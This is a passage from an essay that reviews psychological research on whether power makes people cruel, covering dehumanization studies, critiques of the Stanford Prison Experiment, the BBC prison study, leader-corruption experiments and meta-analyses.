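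The Ascent of Human scale, a more direct measure, gives a different result. Participants see a drawing of human evolution, from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human, and mark how evolved they consider a group to be. Psychologists call a low rating blatant dehumanization, because its meaning is obvious to the person giving it. For a doctoral thesis at McMaster University, Johnson (2023) ran two studies and found that power had no effect on these ratings. In one, people reported how powerful they felt and then rated various social groups. So power may slightly lower people's opinion of a partner's more refined qualities, but there's little sign that it makes them regard whole groups as subhuman.

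### Violence for gain and violence as punishment

Even if power did lead to dehumanization, that wouldn't show that dehumanization leads to cruelty. Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham addressed that second link in 2017 by distinguishing instrumental violence from moral violence. A robber who shoots a shopkeeper commits instrumental violence, because he wants the money and would be just as happy to get it without firing. Someone who beats up the man who attacked his sister commits moral violence, because he wants the man to be hurt and thinks the man deserves it.

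They predicted that dehumanization would affect the two differently. For a robber with any conscience, the victim's suffering is a reason to hold back, and that reason weakens if he thinks the victim can't feel or think very much. The brother wants the attacker to suffer, so he would have less reason to go ahead if he believed the attacker couldn't really feel it.

Their experiments clearly supported the first half of this. According to Chicago Policy Review's *How Our Perceptions of Victims’ Humanity Increases Some Violence, But Not All*, dehumanizing victims increased instrumental violence but not moral violence. Researchers replicated the finding in 2024.

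It is less certain that seeing victims as more human makes moral violence more likely. In *Our Enemies Are Human. That’s Why We Want To Kill Them*, a Behavioral Scientist article for a general audience, Rai and his colleagues write that moral violence only emerges when attackers see their victims as able to think and feel. But Chicago Policy Review calls the evidence on this point inconclusive. Failing to find that dehumanization increases moral violence does not show that moral violence requires a victim who seems human.

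The distinction separates two kinds of harm by rulers that can look alike from outside. A ruler who floods a valley to build a dam wants the electricity, and he will find it easier to drive out the villagers if he thinks of them as simple people who won't mind much. A ruler who tortures former allies for plotting against him has to believe that they made promises, broke them and can regret it, which means seeing them as human. If power increases dehumanization, we should expect it to make the flooding more likely, but the torture would need some other explanation, such as fear of losing power or anger at disloyalty.

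### What revenge and sadism require

Revenge usually requires a victim with a fairly complex mind. The avenger wants the victim to suffer, and often to know who is punishing him and why. The victim can understand this only if he can remember the offense and connect it with the punishment. People sometimes kick a machine that doesn't work, but few would spend years planning revenge on it.

Sadism, whether a passing pleasure or a lasting trait, requires less. The victim must be able to suffer, and the sadist must believe that they can, but the victim needn't have done anything wrong or understand what is happening. Some people enjoy tormenting animals, for example. So animalistic dehumanization is compatible with sadism, because someone who sees prisoners as animals can still believe that they feel pain. Mechanistic dehumanization is much harder to reconcile with sadism. A guard who really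 thought of prisoners as unfeeling objects would get no more satisfaction from hurting them than from damaging furniture.

People who humiliate others may understand their victims' humanity very well, even though this kind of cruelty may look like the clearest example of dehumanization. A guard who forces an elderly professor to crawl and bark like a dog is treating him as an animal, but the guard's enjoyment depends on knowing that the professor has dignity to lose. Ordering a dog to do the same would be pointless, because a dog can feel pain but has no such dignity to lose.

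The evidence on dehumanization therefore bears mostly on callousness and on cruelty for gain. It still matters because a ruler who regards his subjects as objects may be willing to do them enormous harm for a small benefit, even if, like the prison governor saving fuel, he would stop once he no longer benefited.

### Objections to the concept

Some critics doubt that dehumanization explains even this much. The philosopher Kate Manne argued in 2016 that defenders of this explanation overestimate how much recognizing others as human inclines us to treat them decently, according to The Hedgehog Review (2021). On this view, people can recognize someone as human and still hate them as a rival or a traitor.

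The British psychologist Harriet Over developed the criticism in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021). Propagandists compare the groups they attack to rats, lice and snakes, and many psychologists have concluded that people who believe the propaganda see the victims as less than human and therefore feel free to harm them. Over argued that even in the most extreme cases, people don't treat the victims like nonhuman things. Persecutors have made victims sign confessions, for example, which they wouldn't demand of an animal. She also pointed out that people who deny their victims some human qualities readily grant them others. Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as vermin, but also as cunning conspirators, which only humans can be. Finally, she questioned whether dehumanization causes the harm.

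Several researchers whose work she had criticized replied. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, accused her of attacking a "straw man" and ignoring much of the evidence. They argued that dehumanization is a matter of degree. A person may see others as somewhat lacking in human qualities without mistaking them for animals, so examples of victims who were obviously treated as people don't refute the theory. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, found her suggestions for future research useful but her objections exaggerated.

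The reply that dehumanization comes in degrees is fair, but it makes the theory less dramatic. If dehumanization includes rating a colleague as slightly less conscientious, then most people probably do it every week, and it can't by itself explain why a few of them commit atrocities. A milder definition also makes dehumanization harder to distinguish from ordinary dislike. "Childish" and "uncivilized" describe people who lack uniquely human qualities, but they are also insults. A student who gave the Aurelians those ratings may have thought them less human or just had a low opinion of them.

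Traits that are both distinctively human and bad can help distinguish dehumanization from hatred. Only humans can be hypocritical or treacherous in the full sense, so someone who regarded a group as animals should be less inclined to use those words about them, while someone who simply hated the group would use them freely. Brennan and colleagues (2024) found that attributing bad character to people predicted harm better than denying them human qualities did. That fits Rai and colleagues' findings on moral violence, since people who want to punish someone generally believe that the person is wicked.

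If Brennan and colleagues are right, a ruler who thinks his subjects are simple is less worrying than one who thinks they are treacherous. Absolute rulers often have reason to suspect treachery, since anyone close to them could profit from their fall. We can't learn from the experiments on uniquely human traits whether power makes people quicker to see others as wicked, which may be the more important question.

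## The Stanford Prison Experiment

In most of the experiments described so far, participants with power could do little harm with it. The Stanford Prison Experiment gave students several days of control over other students' food, sleep and movements, and some of them used it cruelly. Lecturers have taught it for decades as evidence that a social role can make people act cruelly.

### Six days in a basement

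In the summer of 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his team advertised in a newspaper for men to take part in a study of "prison life" for $15 a day. Haney, Banks and Zimbardo report in *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* that 75 men replied. The researchers chose the 24 who seemed most stable and mature, and randomly assigned half to be guards and half to be prisoners. One man withdrew and two reserves stayed at home, which left eleven guards and ten prisoners.

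Local police "arrested" the prisoners at their homes. At the mock prison, in the basement of Stanford's psychology building, staff stripped them and gave each one a smock, a stocking cap, an ankle chain and a number to replace his name. The guards wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses, carried wooden batons and worked eight-hour shifts in groups of three. Zimbardo acted as superintendent and an undergraduate, David Jaffe, as warden. According to the researchers' report, they told the guards to keep a "reasonable degree of order", forbade physical violence and let them work out the details.

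The guards soon did much more than keep order. After the first day, they treated eating, sleeping and using the toilet as privileges that prisoners had to earn. Roll calls grew from ten minutes to several hours. In the filmed incidents, guards made 27 of the 32 threats and 61 of the 67 insults. The researchers tended to film dramatic moments, so an average hour was probably less hostile than the recordings suggest. Zimbardo (2018) reports in *Philip Zimbardo's Response to Recent Criticisms of the Stanford Prison Experiment* that on the fifth night, three guards made prisoners simulate sex with each other for nearly ten minutes while the guards shouted abuse and laughed.

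Only some of the guards behaved like this. Haney and colleagues judged that at least a third became far more aggressive than the researchers would have expected in a simulation. Others were strict but kept to the rules, and a few rarely used their power at all. Zimbardo later wrote that one or two guards on each shift grew steadily meaner, which would be three to six of the eleven. None of the milder guards intervened.

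The experiment was supposed to last two weeks, but the researchers stopped it after six days because the reactions were much more intense than they had expected. Prisoners had begun to break down on the second day, and the staff eventually released four for severe distress and a fifth for a rash that they thought was psychosomatic. One of the released men, Doug Korpi, has since said that he faked his breakdown, though in an earlier interview he had called his time as a prisoner the most upsetting experience of his life. The remaining prisoners were delighted when the experiment ended, while most of the guards seemed sorry. Some guards had stayed on after their shifts without extra pay.

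The guards' comments describe different states of mind. One was struck by "how little I felt for them", which is callousness. Another said that power "can be a great pleasure", but someone can enjoy giving orders without enjoying anyone's pain. The laughter on the fifth night looks more like sadism.

Zimbardo blamed the situation for the guards' cruelty. The guards and prisoners had scored about the same on personality tests before the experiment, and the scores didn't predict which guards would turn cruel. Haney and colleagues concluded that a prison could produce cruelty in normal men, and that aggression came naturally from wearing the uniform and using the power that went with it. But with only eleven guards, the correlation between a personality trait and cruelty had to be about 0.6 to be statistically significant, which is very high for a personality test. The researchers also conceded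 that they had made personality less likely to matter by choosing such similar men.

### What the staff told the guards

Zimbardo's conclusion depends on the guards having decided for themselves how to behave. The French researcher Thibault Le Texier challenged this after searching the experiment's archive at Stanford. He published his findings in a 2018 book, whose title means "Story of a Lie", and in further work in 2019. *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, by Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, describes the most important findings.

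Before the prisoners arrived, Zimbardo told the guards that they could make the prisoners feel bored, somewhat afraid and entirely under the staff's control. Jaffe then briefed the guards for five or six hours. He told them to give orders, not requests, and to be inventive with rewards and punishments. When one guard worried that "some of these sadisms" might cause problems, Jaffe said they could get prisoners to the health center very quickly. He had also written 11 of the prison's 17 rules for his own earlier prison study. Afterwards, a guard praised Jaffe's "sado-creative ideas" and described him telling guards to blow their whistles outside the cells in the middle of the night. Another man dropped out because the orientation meeting had convinced him there would be too much harassment.

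The archive also contains an 18-minute recording of Jaffe talking to a reluctant guard, whom In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'* names as John Mark. Mark said he wasn't very tough and would let things cool off if it were up to him. Jaffe answered that every guard had to be "what we call a tough Guard" and that the experiment would fall apart if the guards did. He also gave a moral reason, saying that the team hoped to use the results to argue for prison reform and that, to show the public what brutal guards do, "we have to have guards who behave that way".

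Haslam and colleagues call this identity leadership. A leader persuades people that he and they belong to the same group, and that the group has a noble cause that requires harsh acts. Jaffe said "we", "us" or "our" about once every 30 words. Haslam and colleagues think the guards who turned cruel were enthusiastic followers who tried to work out what the experimenters wanted.

Zimbardo replied that asking someone to be firm is mild compared with the pressure on real prison guards, and that the staff never told anyone to be brutal. He also argued that the guards weren't domineering during the first two shifts, but changed after the prisoners rebelled on the second day and one guard declared them "dangerous". If so, the guards grew harsher because they saw the prisoners as a threat, not necessarily because they saw them as less than human. He also pointed out that some guards stayed decent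 after hearing the same instructions, so the cruel ones must have acted on their own initiative.

That last argument also undermines his original conclusion. The decent guards had the same uniforms and power as the others, so if their behavior shows that the instructions didn't compel anyone to be cruel, it also shows that the role didn't.

But the instructions don't explain everything either. Mark resisted Jaffe's pressure, so the clearest recorded attempt to make a guard cruel failed. Haslam and colleagues accept that they can't prove the staff's leadership made the other guards cruel. The guards also sometimes went beyond anything the staff had asked for. One guard planned to keep a prisoner in solitary confinement all night, longer than the guards' own rules allowed, and tried to hide it from the experimenters, who he thought were too soft. The researchers later learned that harassment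 had often been worse when a guard was alone with a prisoner and away from the recording equipment. It seems likely that the staff encouraged harshness in general and that a few guards then took it further.

Some critics say the guards were only acting. The harshest guard, David Eshelman, said he had modeled himself on the warden in the film *Cool Hand Luke*, and most of the guards told the researchers they had just been playing a role. But none of them doubted that the prisoners' distress was real. A man who knowingly makes someone suffer to give a convincing performance is being cruel, even if he would never have done it without a part to play.

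### No control group

Random assignment allowed a fair comparison between guards and prisoners, but that comparison reveals little because prisoners could hardly punish anyone. To find out whether power made the guards cruel, the researchers needed a second group of guards with similar power whose supervisors encouraged restraint, or at least gave no hint of what they wanted. The eleven guards were also not eleven independent tests. Haney and colleagues noticed that the most hostile guard on each shift tended to take the lead and that the others copied him, so a few unusual men could have influenced how guards behaved throughout the prison.

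In 1979, an Australian team, Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams, compared mock prisons in which guards were told to take an authoritarian, a democratic or a participatory approach. According to Haslam and colleagues, only the authoritarian instructions produced behavior like that at Stanford. Zimbardo counts the study in his favor, because the Australians concluded that hostility in prisons comes mainly from the kind of regime. The study does support his view that the situation matters. But guards in all the prisons had charge of prisoners, so putting some people in charge of others wasn't enough to produce the behavior seen at Stanford. The comparison isn't a perfect test of power, because the milder regimes also gave prisoners more say and so gave guards somewhat less control.

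### Who volunteers for a prison study?

The men at Stanford had answered an advertisement that mentioned prison life, which might have attracted an unusual group. Carnahan and McFarland (2007), in *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*, tested this by recruiting students with two advertisements. One was nearly identical to the 1971 advertisement for a psychological study of prison life, and the other left out the words "of prison life". People who answered the prison advertisement scored significantly higher on several traits associated with abusive behavior, including aggressiveness, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism and narcissism.

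This selection effect could explain why so many of the guards were harsh, since a random sample of students might have included fewer men willing to go along with Jaffe's suggestions. Carnahan and McFarland, quoted in the British Psychological Society's magazine The Psychologist, suggested that similar people, once together, may have "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse". But the effect can't explain why the guards behaved differently from the prisoners, because both groups came from the same volunteers and were assigned their roles at random.

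This finding may not fully apply to the Stanford experiment. Carnahan and McFarland studied a different generation of students and measured who volunteered, not how anyone treated a prisoner. Zimbardo's team also screened its volunteers and kept fewer than a third, which may have removed some of the more aggressive ones. And Zimbardo says none of the participants wanted to be a guard, so they probably didn't sign up hoping to bully people. But real prison guards choose the job, and people who seek high office choose it even more deliberately, so selection may matter more outside the laboratory than it did at Stanford.

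### The BBC prison study

In 2002, British television broadcast a new prison experiment, which the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam had designed with the BBC. They randomly divided 15 men into guards and prisoners for eight days. They forbade violence, as at Stanford, but didn't tell the guards how to behave.

*Rethinking the psychology of tyranny: The BBC prison study* (Reicher and Haslam, 2006) reports that the guards never identified with their role and were reluctant to use their authority, and that the prisoners eventually overcame them. The participants then tried to run the prison as equals. When that began to fail, they became less resistant to a new and harsher regime. Reicher and Haslam concluded that people come to accept tyranny when they are powerless and their groups have failed, which is almost the reverse of the usual lesson of Stanford. On this view, a strong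 group with decent shared values can restrain its members, and the danger comes when such groups collapse.

Zimbardo refused to accept the study as a replication. He thought it showed the influence of being on reality television, if it showed the influence of any situation. The participants wore microphones and knew that their families and colleagues would watch them on national television. The researchers intervened often, made announcements, gave daily psychological tests and let prisoners compete for promotion to guard.

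These are serious objections. The BBC guards expected to be seen on television, and the fear of looking like bullies could account for much of their reluctance. But the Stanford guards were also being watched, by supervisors who wanted them to be tough. In both studies, the guards behaved roughly as the people watching would have wanted. Two small experiments that differed in so many ways can't establish which difference mattered, but the BBC study does show that giving men uniforms and power over prisoners doesn't reliably make them cruel.

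### From the guards to the person in charge

The argument has continued since Zimbardo's death in October 2024. In March 2025, the sociologist Augustine Brannigan drew on Le Texier's research to question the experiment's scientific validity in a guest post for Retraction Watch, *Should Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* The dispute is about why the guards mistreated the prisoners. Few people dispute that they did, and much of the mistreatment is on tape.

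The experiment still supports the conclusion that some ordinary people will mistreat others when an authority gives them a role and a justification. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which began in 1961, provide better evidence for a similar conclusion. In them, an experimenter told people to give someone what they believed were painful electric shocks. Haslam and colleagues note that Milgram's studies used larger samples and tighter controls than the Stanford experiment, and that independent researchers have replicated them. They also report that participants who identify more with the experimenter and his scientific aims are more willing to continue.

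The experiment is weak evidence about how people behave when they answer to nobody. The Stanford guards answered to Zimbardo and Jaffe, and one guard compared the group to employees. Another explained that he had stepped up the harassment because Zimbardo was "not stopping me." The staff gave the guards a cause, told them what was expected and could send them home at any time. An absolute ruler has no superior to please, so he wouldn't face one of the main pressures on the guards. But he also has nobody to restrain him, whereas the staff forbade violence and ended the experiment after six days. Having no superior could therefore make someone either kinder or crueler, and the experiment didn't test which.

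Rulers more often supply the justification. Haslam and colleagues give the example of a 1943 speech in which Heinrich Himmler praised SS officers for remaining decent while they murdered Jews, and said they had acted out of love for their people. The speech may help explain how the officers carried on, but it doesn't explain why Himmler wanted the killing.

Zimbardo himself held the position at Stanford that most resembled a ruler's. The first prisoners broke down on the second day, and he let the experiment run until the sixth. Haney and colleagues, including Zimbardo, admitted that the experimenters had become too personally involved to stay as objective as they should have been. This may be a small example of someone in charge caring less about suffering because he was absorbed in a goal, much as Guinote's theory would predict. But Zimbardo was one man, he answered to a university, and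 he eventually stopped the experiment.

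## Managers and leaders with real control: when power is threatened and when it is secure

The Stanford guards earned the same $15 a day however they treated the prisoners. Managers and political leaders often profit from mistreating people, and they can lose their positions. Several psychologists have therefore given participants control over others' pay or tasks and varied either how much the participants could gain by misusing that control or how competent, respected or safe they felt.

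### Supervisors who could reward and punish

The American psychologist David Kipnis published one of the earliest of these experiments, "Does Power Corrupt?", in 1972. According to MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, twenty-eight business students supervised workers on a simulated job. Half of the supervisors had formal powers, such as giving raises, cutting pay and transferring workers, while the other half could only use persuasion.

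Supervisors with formal powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 32 of them. It isn't surprising that people use the tools they have, and giving someone a raise is hardly an abuse. But afterwards, these supervisors rated their workers as less able and less valuable to the company than supervisors without such powers did, and were less inclined to rehire or promote them. The more often they had tried to influence their workers, the less they thought the workers were worth.

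Supervisors without formal powers were also almost three times as likely to attribute the workers' effort to their own motivation, while those with powers tended to credit something external, such as pay. That may have been a reasonable inference. A supervisor who offers a bonus and then sees output rise can't tell whether the worker was keen or just wanted the money, but one who has only asked can assume the worker was willing. If so, controlling workers with rewards and punishments may lower a manager's opinion of them even if they behave well.

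Finally, Kipnis asked the supervisors whether they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke. Only 35 percent of those with formal powers said yes, compared with 79 percent of those without. If the groups were equal in size, that is 5 of 14 people against 11 of 14, a difference of six people. The supervisors with formal powers also thought less of the workers, but power did not affect their self-esteem.

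MacLellan tried to repeat the experiment for an undergraduate thesis. He searched for earlier replications and asked several prominent researchers, but found none. He e-mailed all the students in business and international development programs at two universities, offering a $10 gift card, and recruited seven people. Each supervised by e-mail two fictitious workers who were supposedly solving Sudoku puzzles in the next room. Three of the seven supervisors openly questioned whether the workers existed.

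Only one of the four supervisors with formal powers threatened to cut a worker's pay, and MacLellan suggested that blatant uses of power had become less acceptable since 1972. But he counted only threats as uses of power, while Kipnis apparently counted raises too. All four supervisors offered raises, so the two results may not differ. MacLellan found no clear differences in how the supervisors rated the workers, but with only seven people he was unlikely to find any. Kipnis's finding therefore remains a plausible result from one small experiment.

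### Dividing money without having to answer for it

A much larger experiment tested what people do when power lets them profit at others' expense. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide real money with followers, who sat in the same room but had no say. Everyone was anonymous, so followers could not identify or retaliate against a leader who took the money.

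A leader with one follower could keep the default payment of 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cost the follower 180. Other leaders had three followers, who split the losses. The selfish options reduced the total payout, since followers lost six points for every five the leader gained. The table shows the estimated share of leaders who chose a selfish option.

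| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues define power as having more people under one's control and more ways to impose one's will on them. By that definition, their result is clear, and it doesn't rely on participants recalling a time when they felt powerful. But it's less clear that power changed the leaders. A leader with three followers could gain 50 points by taking 20 from each instead of 60 from one, which many people would find easier to justify. The fourth option also tripled what a leader could gain, and a larger reward can tempt more people to take from others without making them worse people.

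The second experiment tested whether people break rules they endorse. Before assigning roles, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. About 81 percent chose the default division, 16 percent the generous one and 3 percent the selfish one. The researchers announced these results and then had 168 leaders make 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. All started with one follower and three options. At the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders gained two more followers, and at the third they gained a very selfish fourth option.

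Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish choice beforehand, 47 percent of those with less power avoided it throughout the last ten decisions, but only 19 percent of those with more power did. So most leaders in both groups made a choice they had just said a responsible leader wouldn't make. Leaders earned $59 on average, and one earned $98, which are large sums for a laboratory experiment.

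The timing suggests that temptation caused most of the increase in selfishness. In the group that gained power, the estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five decisions was 20 percent in the first stage, 25 percent after the extra followers arrived and 39 percent once the lucrative option became available. The first increase fell just short of statistical significance, while the second was clearly significant. In the other group the figure stayed between 13 and 15 percent, so being in charge for longer didn't by itself make people greedier.

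The researchers also measured the leaders' testosterone from saliva samples. Selfishness rose with power more than twice as steeply in leaders with high testosterone as in leaders with low testosterone. The men had, on average, over five times as much of the hormone as the women, so the researchers adjusted for sex. A model that treated men and women as separate groups gave essentially the same estimates. But the researchers did not alter anyone's testosterone, so it may have been a marker of something else, such as competitiveness.

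The researchers measured honesty by questionnaire and found that it protected against selfishness less than they had expected. Honest leaders started out less selfish, but gaining power increased their selfishness about as much as other people's. This counts against the idea that power only brings out a disposition people already have, although the testosterone result fits that idea quite well. An organization that chose honest leaders would probably get better behavior at first but would still need to limit what they could take.

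Mead et al. (2018) followed up the testosterone finding. They suspected that power corrupts by making people more narcissistic, especially by making them feel entitled to more than others, and expected this to happen most in people with high testosterone. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) reports that people with more testosterone tended to feel more entitled and to be readier to take advantage of other people. That supports part of the original finding, but it isn't a direct repeat of the money game.

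### Feeling incompetent or looked down on

The Swiss leaders had nothing to fear, and many of them still took the money. Other researchers think insecure power is the real danger. In *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (2009), Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen reported four studies of power and aggression. Two measured the power people had at work, one used a recall task, and one assigned power in the laboratory. In all four, power was associated with more aggression among people who felt incompetent in the area where they had power. In two studies, Fast and Chen boosted some participants' sense of self-worth, and the extra aggression disappeared.

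A boss who feels out of his depth may attack a subordinate because the subordinate's competence embarrasses him. Praise that boosted self-worth made people less aggressive, which suggests that wounded pride plays a part. Three ways of studying power gave similar results, which makes the finding more credible, but all four studies came from the same researchers.

Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012), in *The destructive nature of power without status*, studied respect from others instead of self-confidence. They told 213 students that each would work with a partner they would never meet. Some students were "Idea Producers", a role other students supposedly admired, and the rest were "Workers", who checked for typos and were supposedly looked down on. Each student then decided what the partner had to do to enter a drawing for $50. Students with low power knew that their partner could remove them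 from the drawing if he or she disliked these demands, while students with high power faced no such risk.

The students chose from ten activities. A separate group had rated five of these as the most demeaning, including barking like a dog and saying "I am filthy" five times. Students with power but no status chose 1.12 of the five on average, compared with 0.67 among students who had both (about d = 0.4). The students with both power and status could also humiliate their partners without risk, yet they were no more demeaning than students whose partners could punish them.

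This is one of the few experiments on power in which people gained nothing by harming others. A leader who keeps extra money wants the money, but a student gains no money by making a stranger bark, so the choice looks more like spite. The effect is modest, though, and its p-value of 0.03 is not very strong evidence. The five activities also included counting backwards from 500 in sevens, which is tedious and a little embarrassing but hardly cruel. A student who chose only that activity would have scored close to the average for the worst group.

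Fast and colleagues suggested that the Stanford guards may have humiliated the prisoners because the role gave them power without respect. They suggested the same about the American soldiers who abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Both explanations are possible, but nobody measured how respected the guards or soldiers felt, and the Stanford guards had other reasons to be harsh, including a warden who asked them to be tough.

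The same three researchers later worked with Eric Anicich on surveys of working adults, and again found that power without status was associated with more conflict. *Taming the Lion* (Weick, Vasiljevic and Sedikides, 2018) was a more independent test. It put 260 students into groups of four, each with two randomly chosen managers and two assistants. The groups worked on creative problems for about 40 minutes while the managers gave instructions and kept time. Afterwards, managers reported no more conflict with assistants than assistants did with managers. But managers also felt they had somewhat more status, and people who felt they had more status reported less conflict.

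Weick and colleagues pooled their results with two of Anicich's surveys, for a total of 474 people, and found a correlation of 0.01 between power and conflict. They think two opposing effects nearly cancel out. Power may make people readier to clash with others, but it usually also makes them feel respected, which calms them down. Among people with equal status, the estimated link between power and conflict was 0.10, just short of statistical significance. So power may be somewhat dangerous in the less common case where it comes without respect.

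Conflict is a poor measure of abuse, though. A manager whose staff are too frightened to disagree with him may honestly report that everyone gets on well. Weick and colleagues also asked participants to describe the relationship from the other side's point of view, but this still relied on the same person's impressions. In their other study, they surveyed 100 people on a university campus about aggression and again found no overall link with power, although a link appeared after they adjusted for self-esteem.

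### Leaders who could lose their position

Even a confident and respected leader may have a rival who wants the job. Maner and Mead (2010), in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, ran five experiments on how leaders respond to such threats. In most cases, the leaders acted in their group's interest. But leaders with a strong desire to dominate put themselves first when the hierarchy was unstable and they might lose their power. They withheld useful information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member and kept another capable member from influencing the group's work. Leaders with little desire to dominate did not respond to instability this way.

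The selfish behavior disappeared when the group was competing against a rival group, perhaps because competition made the skilled member useful to the leader as well as threatening. If so, these leaders were weighing what they stood to gain and lose, much as Bueno de Mesquita thinks rulers do, and a leader who excluded a talented colleague might later promote the same person if a competitor appeared. The victims lost influence, but nothing suggests that anyone enjoyed making them suffer.

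Maner and Mead's experiments support both the struggle for power and personality as explanations. Unstable power brought out selfishness only in some leaders, and leaders of that kind behaved well when their power was secure. However, no independent team seems to have repeated the experiments, and a student who may lose a temporary role has much less at stake than a president who may go to prison after leaving office.

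### Control over others and control over one's own life

People in high positions usually gain personal control along with power over others. Psychologists in Poland and Britain tried to separate the two in three surveys published in 2018. In the first, they asked 793 Polish adults how much power they had over others, how much control they had over their own lives, and how verbally aggressive they were. In the second, they asked 445 American employees about their willingness to exploit people. In the third, they asked 557 Polish employees, from assistants to top managers, about both aggression and exploitation.

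People with more power over others also tended to have more personal control. When personal control was equal, those with more power described themselves as more aggressive and exploitative. Personal control had the opposite link with both traits when power was equal, although in the American survey this fell just short of significance. The links were weak. Before the researchers adjusted for personal control, power's correlation with verbal aggression was 0.18 among the Polish adults, and its correlation with exploitation was 0.09 in both surveys that measured it.

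In the third survey, top managers had much more power over others than assistants and other junior staff, and also felt more in control of their lives. The two links largely canceled out, and the managers did not differ significantly from the junior staff in aggression or exploitation. On this account, the worst position is being in charge of other people but having little control over one's own life, like a supervisor who must enforce targets that head office keeps changing.

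These were surveys, so they can't establish cause and effect. Aggressive people may be more likely to claim power over others, and people whose lives are going badly may be both irritable and short of control. One of the statements used to measure verbal aggression, "I can't help getting into arguments when people disagree with me", is also partly about lacking control. The exploitation items don't have this overlap, since they measured willingness to profit at others' expense. But people who exploit others may not admit it, and senior managers may be particularly careful about what they tell an interviewer at work.

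Experimental evidence on the same distinction is less favorable to independence. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated, with 295 people, an experiment that Lammers, Stoker and Stapel published in 2009. Because Stapel committed fraud, the independent replication deserves more weight than the original. In the replication, people with influence over others stereotyped less than people who were only free from others' influence. A manager responsible for people may have to learn what each of them is like, while someone who doesn't depend on anybody can get by with a crude impression.

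The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because stereotyping and aggression are different behaviors. "Personal control" may also mean different things in the surveys and in the experiment. A nurse can feel in control of her life while depending on her colleagues every day. An absolute ruler would have great influence over others and very little need of them, and these studies didn't test such an extreme combination.

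### How much security helps

Researchers have offered security as a remedy for aggression, but it seems to work better against some kinds of harm than others. Fast and his coauthors found that respected people with power didn't demean someone when they safely could. The leaders in Bendahan's study were just as safe, but many took their followers' money. The difference may be that taking the money was profitable. Feeling secure removes a reason to lash out at people, but it would probably leave a leader about as greedy as before.

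Security also depends partly on what a person expects. The management researcher Trevor Foulk and his colleagues ran an experiment in which they made employees feel powerful on some workdays and not on others. On the days they felt powerful, employees reported being more abusive toward their co-workers and thought their co-workers had been ruder to them. The experiment compared each employee's reports across days, so the results can't be explained by more abusive people having reached higher positions.

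The co-workers may really have been ruder, perhaps in response to the abuse. But feeling powerful may also have led people to expect more deference and to take ordinary treatment as a slight. This would fit Mead's suggestion that power makes people feel more entitled. If so, more power would not necessarily make someone feel more respected, because they would also need more respect to be satisfied.

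Flattery might not help either. Weick and colleagues warned that boosting self-worth could backfire with narcissists, who already tend to respond aggressively to criticism. The evidence that praise makes powerful people less aggressive comes from ordinary employees and students, few of whom were probably extreme narcissists. A leader with complete control might also wonder whether the praise was sincere, since nobody around him could safely withhold it.

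The experiments were too short to show much about how these effects would develop over time. Bendahan's first experiment took about 15 minutes, and the student managers in Weick's groups worked for about 40. The low-power leaders in Bendahan's second experiment didn't grow more selfish over 15 decisions, but that is weak evidence about what 15 years of power would do. People could become greedier as they got used to taking things, or they could lose interest in money once they had plenty of it. Weick and colleagues cite research by Peter Strelan and others in which power made people who were used to having it less vengeful, which is some reason to think that long experience of power can calm people.

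The stakes were also so low that most victims would soon have forgotten the loss. Students who wouldn't take $10 from a stranger might take far more if it would make them rich, and students who did take $10 might still refuse to seriously hurt anyone. Even so, the studies count against assuming that a ruler would treat people well just because obedient AI had made him secure. He would have less reason to humiliate a rival, but he might still evict a village that was in the way of something he wanted.

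## What the pooled studies and replications show

Most of the experiments described so far were small, and independent researchers have repeated only a few of them. A meta-analysis partly makes up for small samples by averaging the results of many studies, but it can't fix bad study design or publication bias.

### Three meta-analyses

Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior*, came closest to studying harm. They combined 132 samples from 95 articles and found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with more status behaved more ethically. They report that both links arose partly from how people think about moral questions, and that this pattern was stronger where people more readily accept large differences in power. But unethical behavior is a broad category that includes acts such as padding an expense claim,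 which don't necessarily make anyone suffer.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 estimates from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. It included only experiments that briefly gave people power or a feeling of power. Power had no significant effect on helping, donating, cooperating and similar behavior. The average effect was about −0.08 on a scale much like d, whether researchers observed behavior or relied on participants' own reports.

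The individual estimates behind that average varied widely, from −2.20 to 1.89. Power made people considerably more helpful when others could see them (0.75) but somewhat less helpful when nobody could (−0.37, just short of significance). Power also increased helping when a request appealed to people's own interests, but not when it appealed to their concern for others. Perhaps powerful people are generous mainly when it benefits them. If so, a ruler who no longer cared what anyone thought of him would have less reason to be kind.

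However, the ten estimates for visible helping come from only four sources. Two of those sources list experiments with identical group sizes and proportions of women, so the same experiments may appear twice. The appendix also contains errors. About 20 of the 106 estimates are negative but have intervals that are mostly or entirely positive. Zhu and colleagues probably reversed the signs of these estimates so that negative always meant less helping, but forgot to reverse the intervals. If the intervals are right and the estimates' signs are wrong, correcting them would raise a simple average by about 0.2, and power would appear to make people slightly more helpful.

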